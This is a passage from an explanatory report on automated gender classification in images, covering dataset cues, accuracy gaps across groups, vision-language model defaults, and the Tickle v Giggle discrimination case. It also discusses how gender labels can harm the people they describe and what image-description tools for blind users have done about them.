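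Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, repeated the work with 2,005 people. Their best network was 63% accurate on the iris and 81% on pictures that included the area around the eye. Both figures fell when they left women with makeup out of the training data. The iris may still hold a weak signal, and research on it continues. *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images* (2025) surveys the methods and lists surveillance as one application.

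### Hiding the person

Ordinary photographs contain many more such cues. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid different parts of the pictures in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and trained a standard image classifier on each altered set. They tested each classifier on pictures altered in the same way.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen picture labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen picture labelled "male". Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. COCO is 69% male, so a model that always answered "male" would have an accuracy of 69% but an AUC of only 50%.

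| What the classifier could see | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, without the background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6% |
| The person's silhouette, without the background | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.7% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A blank rectangle where the person was, without the background | 58.3% |
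| Three numbers: the picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

When a rectangle covered the person's face, hair and clothes, the classifier still ranked about 71% of pairs correctly. It associated city backgrounds with "female" and sports scenes with "male". With the background removed too, it had only the rectangle's size and position, but still did better than chance. People labelled female took up 18% of the picture on average and people labelled male 13%, because the photographs more often showed women close up.

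The average colour is probably a useful cue to gender for similar reasons. Meister and colleagues point out that many of the men were pictured on grassy sports fields, while many of the women had lighter skin and were shown in close-up.

Another of their models was given only a list of which of COCO's 80 object types were present in an image, and it reached an AUC of 75.4%. Among the strongest signs of "male" were skateboards, ties and snowboards, and of "female", hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears. Even using just ten object types chosen at random gave an AUC of 58%.

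These experiments show which cues are available, but a model may rely on them very little when the person is visible. In that case, removing the background lowered the AUC by only 0.7 points. The classifier was also more confident about people in unstereotypical settings, such as a woman playing tennis, when they were visible.

The background may predict gender labels partly because COCO's caption writers sometimes guessed a person's gender. If so, a classifier that learns to associate surfing with "male" is partly learning how the writers guess. With a rectangle over the person, the AUC was lower on Open Images (about 63%) than on COCO, and Open Images annotators could answer "unknown". This is only weak evidence that guessing matters, because the two datasets differ in other ways.

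Meister and colleagues conclude that a gender classifier may be predicting "a nearly incoherent concept", such as the gender expression of whoever is most likely to hold an umbrella. That seems too strong for a clear portrait, where the label mostly follows the person's appearance, but it fairly describes the label given to someone seen from behind at a bus stop.

### Equal numbers of men and women

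A common first remedy is to train on as many women as men. The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, did this when it built a classifier to count men and women in news photographs and image searches. Its report *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) describes eight training sets of the same size, each half men and half women. Seven each drew on a different collection of photographs, and the eighth mixed all seven.

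The model trained on the mixture was 87% accurate on new pictures from all seven collections, compared with 74% to 82% for the others. But six of the eight models were more accurate for men, and two were more accurate for women. A model with an overall accuracy of 76% could classify 93% of the men correctly and only 60% of the women. Pew Research Center couldn't fully explain why some models were more accurate for men and others for women.

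In *How does a computer ‘see’ gender?*, Pew Research Center also covered parts of its employees' faces to see what would change the label. Covering the middle of the face sometimes changed it, but so did covering an ear or part of the forehead. An area that changed the label for one person often had no effect for another. This would be expected if a model adds up many weak cues, because removing any of them can change the result for someone near the dividing line between labels.

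### Why darker-skinned women had the most errors

Most of a classifier's errors can fall on one group even when the pictures are clear. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in spring 2017. They assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with official portraits of 1,270 politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, because two existing test collections were mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%). A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker.

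The services' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The table gives the share of each group that they mislabelled.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Skin colour alone can't explain these results, because Face++ mislabelled about a third of the darker women but almost none of the darker men. Picture quality doesn't explain them either. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had supplied consistent pictures of people with many skin types. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women there and made no errors on the other groups.

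*Gender Shades* suggests that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of showing gender that were rare in the training data. The researchers couldn't test this, because the companies didn't disclose that data. A later study from 2018 offers some support. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study found commercial classifiers relied more on lips, eyes, cheeks and makeup than on skin or hair length. A woman without makeup would then be more likely to be labelled "male", whatever her skin colour. But the finding doesn't establish how much of the gap in *Gender Shades* comes from makeup and how much from face shape.

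Scheuerman and colleagues' 2019 test on Instagram pictures found much higher accuracy for women overall. But its figures combine all skin types, so they don't show whether the gap for darker-skinned women had closed.

### Men with Down syndrome and the label "sexy"

Rondina and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on people with Down syndrome, a group that earlier tests had left out. They collected 200 pictures of people with the syndrome and 200 of people without it, each set half male, and sent them to Amazon's and Clarifai's services. The paper appeared online in 2025 but comes from a 2023 conference, so it describes older versions of the software.

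| Share labelled correctly | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls with Down syndrome | 100% | 97% |
| Men and boys with Down syndrome | 85% | 85% |
| Women and girls without it | 99% | 98% |
| Men and boys without it | 94% | 97% |

Here the software mislabelled male faces most often. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or teenagers, and people also generally find children's faces harder to sort by sex. The group with Down syndrome was younger than the comparison group, which included people up to age 85, so age may account for part of the difference. Still, about 5% of the software's answers for males with Down syndrome were both wrong and given with at least 99% confidence, the threshold Amazon recommends for sensitive uses.

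The services also described the pictures in words, and the stereotypes were easier to see in these descriptions. Clarifai gave 316 labels about attractiveness to women and girls and 135 to men and boys, but gave most of its labels about education to males. It used "sexy" only for faces that its gender classifier had labelled female, both with and without Down syndrome. Schwemmer and colleagues found that Google's software likewise gave congresswomen more labels about appearance than congressmen. Clarifai's gender labels and descriptive labels come from separate models, so both models had probably learned from pictures with similar associations.

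### What VLMs guess when nobody can tell

Newer models usually avoid such labels when a user only asks for a description. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, May 2026) tests whether the stereotypes remain. The researchers used Google's Gemini to generate over 800 pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations. A person checked every picture and removed any with visible signs of gender.

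Four VLMs then got two requests. The first was to describe what the person was doing. Two versions of Qwen and one of InternVL almost always used neutral words such as "the person", but the fourth model, LLaVA, described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male.

The second request was to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table lists how often each model answered "male", along with women's share of the occupation in the United States.

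| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
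| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models were more likely to answer "female" for makeup artists and nurses than for firefighters, as job stereotypes would predict. But the models, like human annotators, also had a strong male default, which outweighed the stereotype for hairdressers and florists. When the researchers prompted one model to explain its guess about a florist, its response described flower shops as "typically associated with women", included the caveat that the job isn't specific to one gender, and gave "male" as the answer.

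These pictures have no correct answer, so the percentages measure the models' assumptions, not their accuracy. The pictures were synthetic, and all four models are small, open-weight models. Larger commercial models could behave differently.

### What happens inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked at what the models compute before they answer. A VLM divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. The researchers converted these numbers into the form the model uses for words. For each patch, they found the 20 closest words in a list with equal numbers of male words, such as "father", and female ones, such as "mother". The score is:

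score = (female words − male words) / 20

If 13 of the closest words are female and 7 are male, the score is 0.3, a lean towards female. The score for a whole picture is the average score of the 5% of patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

The scores leaned male throughout the layers for firefighters and female throughout for makeup artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply near the end, sometimes to the male side. So these models had learned to associate hairdressing with women but still often answered "male".

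Changing only the colour of clothing in a picture also changed the scores. A pink hat on a construction worker cut the lean toward male by about half, and a nurse's score leaned more than twice as far toward female in pink scrubs as in blue ones.

A score like this could reflect something that doesn't affect the answer. To test that, the researchers removed the numerical direction that separates female words from male ones from a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of nurses the model called female dropped from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. Adding a female direction could also change "male" answers to "female", while adding a random direction of the same size didn't. This is good evidence that the association affects the output, but it comes from one model and small sets of pictures.

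The measure has other limits. It depends on a method for converting picture data into word form that is less reliable in the early layers, and the researchers didn't test an alternative. The word list covers only two genders. In a check on ten real photographs per occupation, the scores followed a similar course to those for synthetic pictures, but the match was statistically significant only for construction workers, not for nurses. The paper's title calls the late drop "suppression", which goes a little beyond the evidence because nobody has identified the mechanism that causes it.

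### How a classifier can exaggerate its data

A model's output can be more stereotyped than its training data, an effect called bias amplification. To measure it for an activity or object, researchers first calculate the share of its pictures that have each gender label:

b(activity, gender) = pictures with that activity and gender / all pictures with that activity

Amplification is the share in the model's predictions minus the share in the training data, for whichever gender is more common in the data:

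amplification = b(predictions) − b(training data)

Suppose 70 of 100 skateboarders in the training data are men and 30 are women. The model is then tested on 100 new skateboarders with the same mix. Sixty are clearly visible, and the model labels them correctly, 42 as men and 18 as women. The other 40 are too far away to tell, so the model labels them all "man", the more common label for skateboarders in training. In total it labels 82 as men and 18 as women, so the amplification is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12.

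The model made 12 mistakes, the fewest possible with those pictures, and each one labeled a woman as a man. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, proposes reducing amplification by constraining a model's predictions across a whole collection. In the example, such a constraint could require the model to label 30 people as women. To reach that total, the model would have to label 12 of the 40 distant people as women without being able to tell which ones are. If it picked them at random, the total would be right, but it would mislabel about 17 people instead of 12.

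Amplification can't explain all of the VLMs' guesses. Women are 26% of American chefs, but the models labelled none of the chefs female, which looks like amplification if the training pictures resemble the workforce. On the same assumption, amplification would lead the models to label almost every hairdresser female, but they did the opposite. Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't settle why the models default to male, but they doubt it is simply because training data show more men.

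### From stereotyped pictures to new training data

Many critics worry about a feedback loop in which models learn stereotypes from pictures and then label the pictures that train later models. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Photographs show men and women in different settings | Measured in COCO and Open Images |
| Annotators guess "male" when they can't tell, especially in some settings | The pattern of labels is measured; that annotators rely on the setting is inferred |
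| Classifiers learn to use the setting | Measured, by hiding the person |
| Models produce stereotyped labels and captions | Measured for obscured people; the effect is small in captions of clear photographs |
| Developers train new models on those labels and captions | Documented for labels; whether stereotypes grow as a result is inferred |

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) found a small effect in captions. They asked six vision-language models to caption photographs that each showed one person with an unambiguous gender label. The share of captions with the wrong gender differed by less than two percentage points between men and women. Captions that mentioned no gender counted as correct.

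In the same study, the researchers shifted models' output without any training by putting sample pictures and texts in the prompt. They asked the models to choose "his" or "her" for someone pictured at work. One model, Qwen-VL, chose wrongly for 85.5% of the women when all eight examples showed men, and for 9.7% when all eight showed women. The examples had much less effect on captions and none on answers to general questions about a picture. Because the examples were in the prompt and not in the training data, the results suggest how stereotyped training data might affect a later model but don't measure that effect.

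The last step of the loop already happens in research. Girrbach and colleagues trained their gender classifier on labels from VLMs, though their filtering and "unclear" category reduced the risk.

The skew doesn't necessarily grow each time a model is trained on another model's labels. Suppose a second model is trained on the first one's labels for the skateboarders, 82 men and 18 women. If it can still recognise the 60 clearly visible people and labels the other 40 "man", it will also output 82 men and 18 women. Its amplification would be 0.82 − 0.82 = 0, so an auditor who compared its output only with its own training data would find nothing wrong. The skew would grow if the second model relied so heavily on skateboards that it began to mislabel clearly visible women.

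### Balanced data and alignment training

Developers can reasonably reply that better data will solve these problems. More varied data helps, as the higher accuracy of Pew's mixed model suggests. A training set with more darker-skinned women would probably have reduced the errors reported in *Gender Shades*.

Training on equal numbers of men and women is not enough, though. All of Pew's models were trained this way and still made more errors on one gender. Meister and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments on a balanced version of the data. A collection with as many women as men can still show the men on skateboards and the women with handbags. To remove those cues, a developer would also have to balance every object, along with backgrounds, poses, distances from the camera and colours.

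Xiang and colleagues found a similar limit with examples in prompts. Some systems choose examples that resemble the new picture, and they chose mostly pictures of men when the collection had twice as many men as women. Balancing the collection removed only part of the resulting bias, because the system could still choose mostly men for a particular picture.

Another approach is to delete the parts of a picture that reveal gender. Meister and colleagues examined a method that learns to do this and found that 76.8% of the pixels it deleted were in the background. Background usually fills most of a picture, so this doesn't mean the method left the person intact. But it erased about a fifth of the background on average, including parts that a model might need to recognise objects.

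Alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, appears more successful. The neutral descriptions from Qwen and InternVL are what such training should produce, and a caption that says "a person" can't misgender anyone. Yet the same models called nearly every hairdresser male when they had to choose a gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined Qwen2-VL before this training and found a milder form of the late drop in the female scores, so the training neither created the pattern nor removed it.

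Whether that matters depends on what the developer asks for. A developer who wants captions can let the model write "a person" when the picture doesn't show gender, but if a database requires "male" or "female" for everyone, the model has to choose one even when the figure is obscured.

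## What happens when the label is used on a person

A gender label in a dataset doesn't affect the person in the photograph until somebody acts on it. When an app, a shop or an employer does, the label can harm people in at least four ways. A more accurate classifier would prevent only some of these harms, because a correct label can also cause harm.

| Harm | Example | Can a correct label cause it? |
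|---|---|---|
| Misgendering | A hotel robot greets Robin, who is nonbinary, as "sir" | No |
| Denial of access | A women-only app rejects a woman's selfie | Yes, if the rule about who may enter is itself unfair |
| Exposure | A door camera labels a trans woman "male" in front of colleagues who didn't know she was trans | Yes. The label "male" can expose a trans man who hasn't told his family |
| Differential treatment | A screen advertises salad to women and meat to men | Yes |

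### Misgendering by people and by software

Most of the evidence on misgendering and distress concerns how people treat each other. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) cites studies that link misgendering to feelings of stigma, social exclusion and oppression. It also cites a US survey in which 41% of transgender respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 4.6% of the general population. Among respondents whose colleagues regularly misgendered them, the figure was 56%.

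The survey can't show how much of that difference misgendering caused, because someone whose colleagues use the wrong pronouns may also face harassment or fear losing their job. None of these figures measures the effect of being misgendered by software.

Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 trans people by phone, including three who worked in technology, about what they expected from software that infers gender. The researchers described uses in marketing, security and robotics, and asked the interviewees to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong. The answers are predictions, because no one was reacting to a label that software had actually given them. All 13 expected some harm, but they disagreed about how it would compare with misgendering by a person.

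| Misgendering by software would be | Interviewees | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 7 | It adds to what people already do, nobody can correct it on the spot, and computers seem objective |
| The same | 3 | People designed the software, so its mistakes are human ones |
| Less bad | 3 | The fault lies with the machine or its designers, and there is less intention behind it |

One interviewee in the first group called misgendering "death by a thousand paper cuts" and didn't want robots to add to it. Another said that a person's perception is uncertain, whereas a computer's label would feel like a precise mathematical analysis. A technologist in the third group expected to think "this machine is stupid" and to blame the assumptions behind its design.

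Much of this disagreement is about how much authority a computer has. If people who trust computers are hurt more by a wrong label, a company that advertises its classifier as 99% accurate may increase the harm to the people it mislabels.

The interviewees also feared what others might do with the software. One imagined detectors at the doors of public toilets in states that restrict which toilets trans people may use. Others worried about violence, losing a job after software revealed they were trans, and a government using the technology to keep trans people out of public employment. One man thought the software might flag trans people as impostors, since people already accuse them of using false identities online.

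These are fears about possible uses, from a small group recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and flyers in community centres. Hamidi and colleagues didn't interview cisgender people, who might object to some of the same things. One interviewee pointed out that the software could misread their cisgender relatives just as easily.

None of the 13 interviewees could think of a benefit for the people the software labels. The scenarios didn't include image descriptions for blind people, so we can't infer what the interviewees would have thought of those. Hamidi and colleagues recommended that designers leave gender out when they don't need it, and otherwise tell users that it is being used, let them opt out and let them describe their gender in their own words. They didn't call for an outright ban.

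### A women-only app and its selfie check

An Australian court case documents in unusual detail how gender software controlled access to Giggle for Girls, a social networking app that Sall Grover founded for women. The trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2024), sets out her reasons for founding it.

Grover had the idea after her therapy for sexual abuse emphasised the value of a strong support network. She wanted an online refuge where women could look for work or flatmates, get advice and date other women, without stalking, harassment or unsolicited sexual pictures from men. Soon after a test version came out in February 2020, the app received over 5,000 applications from people who looked male to her in their selfies.

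Grover believes that only people who were female at birth are women, so she thinks an app that admits trans women is no longer female-only. In a Twitter exchange in January 2021, she said she had a lot of empathy for trans women who were afraid to go swimming, but that women valued female spaces for camaraderie and safety. She suggested that trans women should have the same with each other. The trial judge accepted that her views were genuine. After she lost on appeal, IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* quoted her as saying the case was about whether women "still have the right to single-sex spaces based on biological sex".

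To keep men out, the app used gender-detection software from Kairos, one of the companies whose confidence scores Scheuerman and colleagues had examined in 2019. Grover considered the software the digital equivalent of what people do every day when they perceive someone's sex. A new user gave a phone number and uploaded a selfie. If the software classified the face as female, the user got in. If not, they saw a message to try again, and the company received no notice of the rejection.

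Grover, her mother and a friend then looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted and blocked anyone who looked male to them. Nobody routinely checked the selfies of people it had turned away. A woman it wrongly rejected could send another selfie or write to the company. Grover said she reviewed the photographs of people who wrote in, but also that one of the company's email addresses received mostly abuse from men, which the team often deleted unread.

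Grover said she had chosen an accuracy level of 94% to stop most men without rejecting women with poor photographs. Customers can't choose how often software is right, so this was probably a threshold for the confidence score, and the error rate can't be worked out from that threshold. If the software really had been 94% accurate for both women and men, it would have rejected 60 of every 1,000 women. On a day when 5,000 men applied, it would have let in 300 of them.

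### How Roxanne Tickle got in and was removed

Roxanne Tickle is a trans woman who has lived as a woman since about 2017. She had gender-affirming surgery in 2019, and in 2020 Queensland issued her a birth certificate that records her sex as female. In February 2021 she uploaded a selfie to Giggle, passed the Kairos check, and was given access to the app. She opened it occasionally but found few people to connect with and never posted.

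Around September 2021, Tickle noticed that she could no longer post or comment. The trial judge concluded that Grover had probably worked through a backlog of selfies, thought Tickle looked male and blocked her. Tickle emailed to ask for help, and Grover replied with an apology and asked for her phone number. Grover later used the number to look up the selfie, again thought it showed a man, and blocked the number.

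The software and a human reviewer came to opposite conclusions about the same photograph. The human reviewer excluded Tickle, although people often propose human review as a safeguard against software errors.

Tickle sued under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act. The Act distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, imposing a condition that disadvantages people with that characteristic. In August 2024 the trial judge found indirect discrimination, because users had to look like cisgender women in their selfies, and awarded Tickle A$10,000. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because nobody had proved that Grover knew Tickle was trans when she blocked her.

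Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, a three-judge Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for Tickle in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). The judges found that Grover had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, first by removing her and then by refusing to let her back in. They raised the award to A$20,000, including A$8,000 for Grover's aggravating conduct.

The judges disagreed with the trial judge and found that it didn't matter whether Grover knew Tickle was trans. Under the Act, "gender identity" includes a person's gender-related appearance as well as how they identify. The Act also covers characteristics that trans women generally have, or that others generally attribute to them. Two of the judges wrote that Tickle's hair and clothing in the selfie presented her as a woman, but that she also had "male facial features". Grover had excluded her because of this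 appearance, which the Act covers.

The court also compared Tickle with a cisgender woman, whom Grover would have let in. That comparison works only if Tickle counts as a woman under the Act, because otherwise Grover could have been treating her differently on account of her sex. The two judges concluded that the Act does not use a narrow or rigid idea of womanhood. They stressed that they were asking the question to apply the Act, not for any scientific, political or religious purpose.

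### What the courts did and did not decide

The courts did not rule that women-only services are unlawful. Grover argued that her app was a "special measure", which the Act allows for achieving equality between men and women. The trial judge thought this defence might well have worked against a claim by a cisgender man. The Full Court held that the defence could not defeat a claim about gender identity, so the court didn't need to decide whether the app promoted equality between men and women. No one argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied.

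The Australian Human Rights Commission adds in its explainer on the case, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), that organisations can still run domestic violence refuges for women and that the commission can grant exemptions for up to five years.

Critics think the court read the defence too narrowly. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) argues that Parliament meant special measures to be a defence against every kind of discrimination the provision lists. The trial judge had called that reading unworkable, since a measure that helps women as a group could then excuse discrimination on any other listed ground.

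Grover asked the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, to hear a further appeal. Six justices refused on 10 September 2026 because they saw no reason to doubt the Full Court's reading of the special-measures provision (*Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026). Law and Religion Australia points out that such a refusal doesn't set a precedent, and the justices did not comment on the meaning of "sex", so they could still consider it in another case. Nieuwoudt (2026) reports in *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle* that the advocacy group Equality Australia called the refusal "a major win", while a Family First Party politician said the party was outraged.

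The courts decided very little about the software. Kairos had admitted Tickle, and both acts of discrimination were decisions Grover made after looking at the selfie herself. The Full Court did not determine how often the software was wrong, whether a business may screen customers with it, or who would have been responsible if it had turned Tickle away.

The ruling could still matter to companies that use such software. A classifier that rejects trans women because of their facial features excludes them for the same reason Grover did. But two of the judges relied partly on Grover's motives, and software has no motives. Another court would have to decide how the test applies when no person has looked at the photograph.

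Grover's argument for a female-only space doesn't depend on gender classifiers, and this one served her purpose badly. By her standard, the software made a mistake when it let Tickle in, while by Tickle's, it was right and Grover was wrong. They would presumably agree that it shouldn't reject a cisgender woman because she has a strong jaw or a blurry camera. Letting users declare their own gender would avoid that mistake, but wouldn't have stopped the men who applied in 2020. Checking birth certificates would stop more of them, but it would reduce everyone's privacy and still admit Tickle, whose certificate lists her as female. A better classifier can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about who counts as a woman.

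### Revealing that someone is trans

A gender label can also reveal that someone is trans, often by contradicting other information. Suppose an office entry system compares a camera's label with the staff file and alerts a guard when the two differ. If the camera labels a trans woman "male" and her file lists her as "female", she would have to explain herself at the door, perhaps in front of colleagues. A photo app could also reveal that she is trans by labelling her childhood pictures "boy" in an album she shares with friends.

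These examples are invented, and the evidence that gender software has exposed people in this way is weak. Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees feared it but didn't report that it had happened to them. Exposure through other routine checks is better documented. Law and Religion Australia describes an employee, known as HGY, who applied for a transfer within the New South Wales health service. As part of a standard check, HGY was asked for any previous names, which were typically female, while the current ones were typically male. HGY knew the person asking, who would also be on the interview panel, and feared harassment and discrimination once the panel knew.

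In September 2026 a tribunal found that this was indirect gender identity discrimination and awarded HGY A$35,000. Law and Religion Australia considers the decision wrong, and points out that it doesn't make it unlawful merely to call a trans person by a former name. Whether or not the decision was right, the check applied to every applicant and could cause distress without anyone being hostile. The same would be true of an automatic gender check at a door, and the person being checked might not know it was happening.

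### When the label is right

The Norwegian pizzeria that advertised salad to women and meat to men would have treated them differently even with a perfect classifier. Better software would have applied the stereotype to more people. If 1,000 women walk past an advertising screen like the pizzeria's, 900 of them see the salad advertisement when the classifier is 90% accurate for women, and 990 see it when the classifier is 99% accurate.

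This harm is arguably very small. A woman who sees a salad ad can still order a pizza with ham, and advertisers have long placed different ads in men's and women's magazines. The higher sales from Japan's vending machines suggest that some customers may even like the results.

But a magazine reader knows which magazine she bought, while customers at the pizzeria learned about the software only because it crashed. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees described a similar billboard. People who don't know that the screen changes can't object to it or see what it shows other people. That matters little when the ad is for a salad, but it would matter a lot if the ad were for a job or a loan. The pizzeria could also have alternated between the two pictures, though it would have lost any extra sales the targeting brought.

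### Image descriptions for blind people

Gender labels are best justified in image descriptions. Many blind people use screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud. To learn what a picture shows, they depend on alt text, a written description attached to the image, but it is often missing. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 0.1% of images on Twitter appeared to have descriptions in 2019. Software can describe every picture immediately, whereas people on VizWiz, a crowdsourcing service, take more than two minutes for each.

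Sighted people usually form an impression of someone's gender from a photograph, and many blind people want the same information. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) studied what blind and low-vision people want from image descriptions on seven kinds of website and app, including news, shopping and dating. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on social networks, participants wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance. Descriptions for this purpose aim to convey perceived gender, which software can estimate well from clear pictures. The objection that a photograph doesn't show gender identity therefore has less force here than it did against Giggle's admission check.

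A sighted person who sees Robin's short hair and loose shirt can think "probably a man" and stay open to correction. A blind person who hears "a man" gets the conclusion without the evidence and can't tell how uncertain it was. Bennett and colleagues mention some evidence that screen reader users trust AI descriptions too much.

For their own study, they interviewed 25 screen reader users, all of whom were nonbinary, transgender, or Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Image descriptions can help these users, but AI also misidentifies them more often than others. The participants wanted more information about people's appearance than they were getting, but were wary of putting it into every description. They thought the right wording depends on what the describer knows about the pictured person's identity. They were both excited and worried about AI descriptions.

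According to Hanley and colleagues' summary of the findings, the interviewees generally preferred concrete visual details to identity categories, except in pictures where someone's race, gender or disability is central to the meaning. The study doesn't show how common these views are among blind people in general, most of whom are cisgender and may care less about a wrong label. But it undermines the idea that the interests of blind people and trans people are simply opposed, since some people are both.

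### What description tools have done

Facebook took the cautious approach when it introduced automatic alt text in 2016. Thirty annotators picked out the most prominent things in each photograph in a sample. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103, including gender, vague words such as "young" and things that were hard for software to learn. It kept "beard" and "jewelry", from which many listeners would guess a gender anyway. It also set a confidence threshold of about 80% for mentioning anything, and as high as 98% for a few sensitive concepts.

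Facebook's research participants had asked for more detail about people, but the company worried about wrong or offensive tags. The resulting descriptions were sparse. An artist showed that the software described an image of President Kennedy in his car, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car." The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". Leaving out gender was only a small part of the problem. The software of the time could only list tags, and "ten men and women, car" would hardly have been better.

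By 2021, Google's image service returned "person" instead of "man" or "woman", Microsoft's captions seemed to mention gender only in some cases, and Seeing AI, an app for blind people, reported people's age and gender.

VLMs can now describe a picture in sentences, which removes much of the technical limit that Facebook faced. Whether they mention gender often depends on the model's defaults, and some models, such as LLaVA, may call people male even when the picture doesn't show their gender. A company that builds a description tool on such a model therefore has to choose a policy on mentioning gender and test whether the model's output follows it, or users will get the model's default wording.

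### Alternatives to guessing

There are several ways to describe a person without guessing their gender, and each has a drawback. The table applies them to the photograph of Robin.

| Approach | Possible description | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from the picture | "A man with short hair" | It is wrong about Robin, and a blind listener can't check it |
| Ask the person | "Robin, who is nonbinary, in a loose shirt" | Someone has to reach Robin, who may not want to answer |
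| Let the person write it | "Me in my favourite shirt" | Most people don't write descriptions |
| Describe visible features | "A person with short hair, no makeup and a loose shirt" | It is longer, and the features can still suggest a gender |
| Leave gender out | "A person in a shirt" | Blind people learn less than sighted people do |

Asking is the most accurate way to learn someone's gender, and several of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees recommended it. It works well for a robot or an app that is already talking to the person. One interviewee pointed out that a robot could ask for a name and use that instead of pronouns. But HGY's case shows that a compulsory question can expose someone just as a camera can, so people need to be able to decline. The system also has to act on the answer. Hamidi and colleagues noted that in 2018 Facebook let users customise the gender on their profiles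 but still chose advertisements according to the binary option they had given when they signed up.

People have the most control over how they are described in a picture when they write the description themselves. They could name a gender, mention only a new haircut or say nothing about appearance. But people rarely write descriptions, and Bennett and colleagues found that some social media sites hid the option or didn't offer it. The person who uploads a picture is also often not the person in it. For example, a wedding guest may post a photograph of 30 people, some of them strangers.

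Describing visible features works for any clear picture and gives blind listeners the evidence to form their own impression. It isn't neutral, because someone has to choose which features to mention. Google's software mentioned hairstyles far more often for congresswomen than for congressmen, and a phrase such as "a chiseled jawline" still suggests a man to many listeners. Describing the same features for everyone, such as hair, clothing and expression, would reduce the bias in which features are mentioned, but some descriptions would still suggest a gender.

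Leaving gender out of a description can't misgender anyone, and it is reasonable when gender has little to do with the picture, as with a distant surfer. But if a news photograph shows one woman at a table of male executives, "ten people at a table" leaves out what most sighted readers would notice first. The describer can often find out how the people in such a photograph identify, because the news report gives their names and pronouns.

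A tool could also combine these approaches. It could describe visible features by default, use a person's own words when they are available, and talk about gender when the listener asks, with a phrase such as "looks masculine" instead of "is a man". That would suit Bennett and colleagues' interviewees, who wanted more information but not in every description. The tool would also need to be able to answer "I can't tell", because VLMs forced to choose a gender for an obscured person often default to "male".

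## What companies and the law allow

Google and Microsoft have removed gender labels from some of their image-analysis products, while Amazon still offers them. EU law largely leaves that choice to the companies. It bans software that infers certain traits from people's bodies, but gender isn't one of those traits, so most legal limits on gender classifiers come from general rules on privacy and discrimination.

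### What Google and Microsoft withdrew

On 19 February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service began labelling people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". In its *Vision release notes*, Google Cloud said it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The notice also cites the company's principle of avoiding unfair bias and mentions no exceptions.

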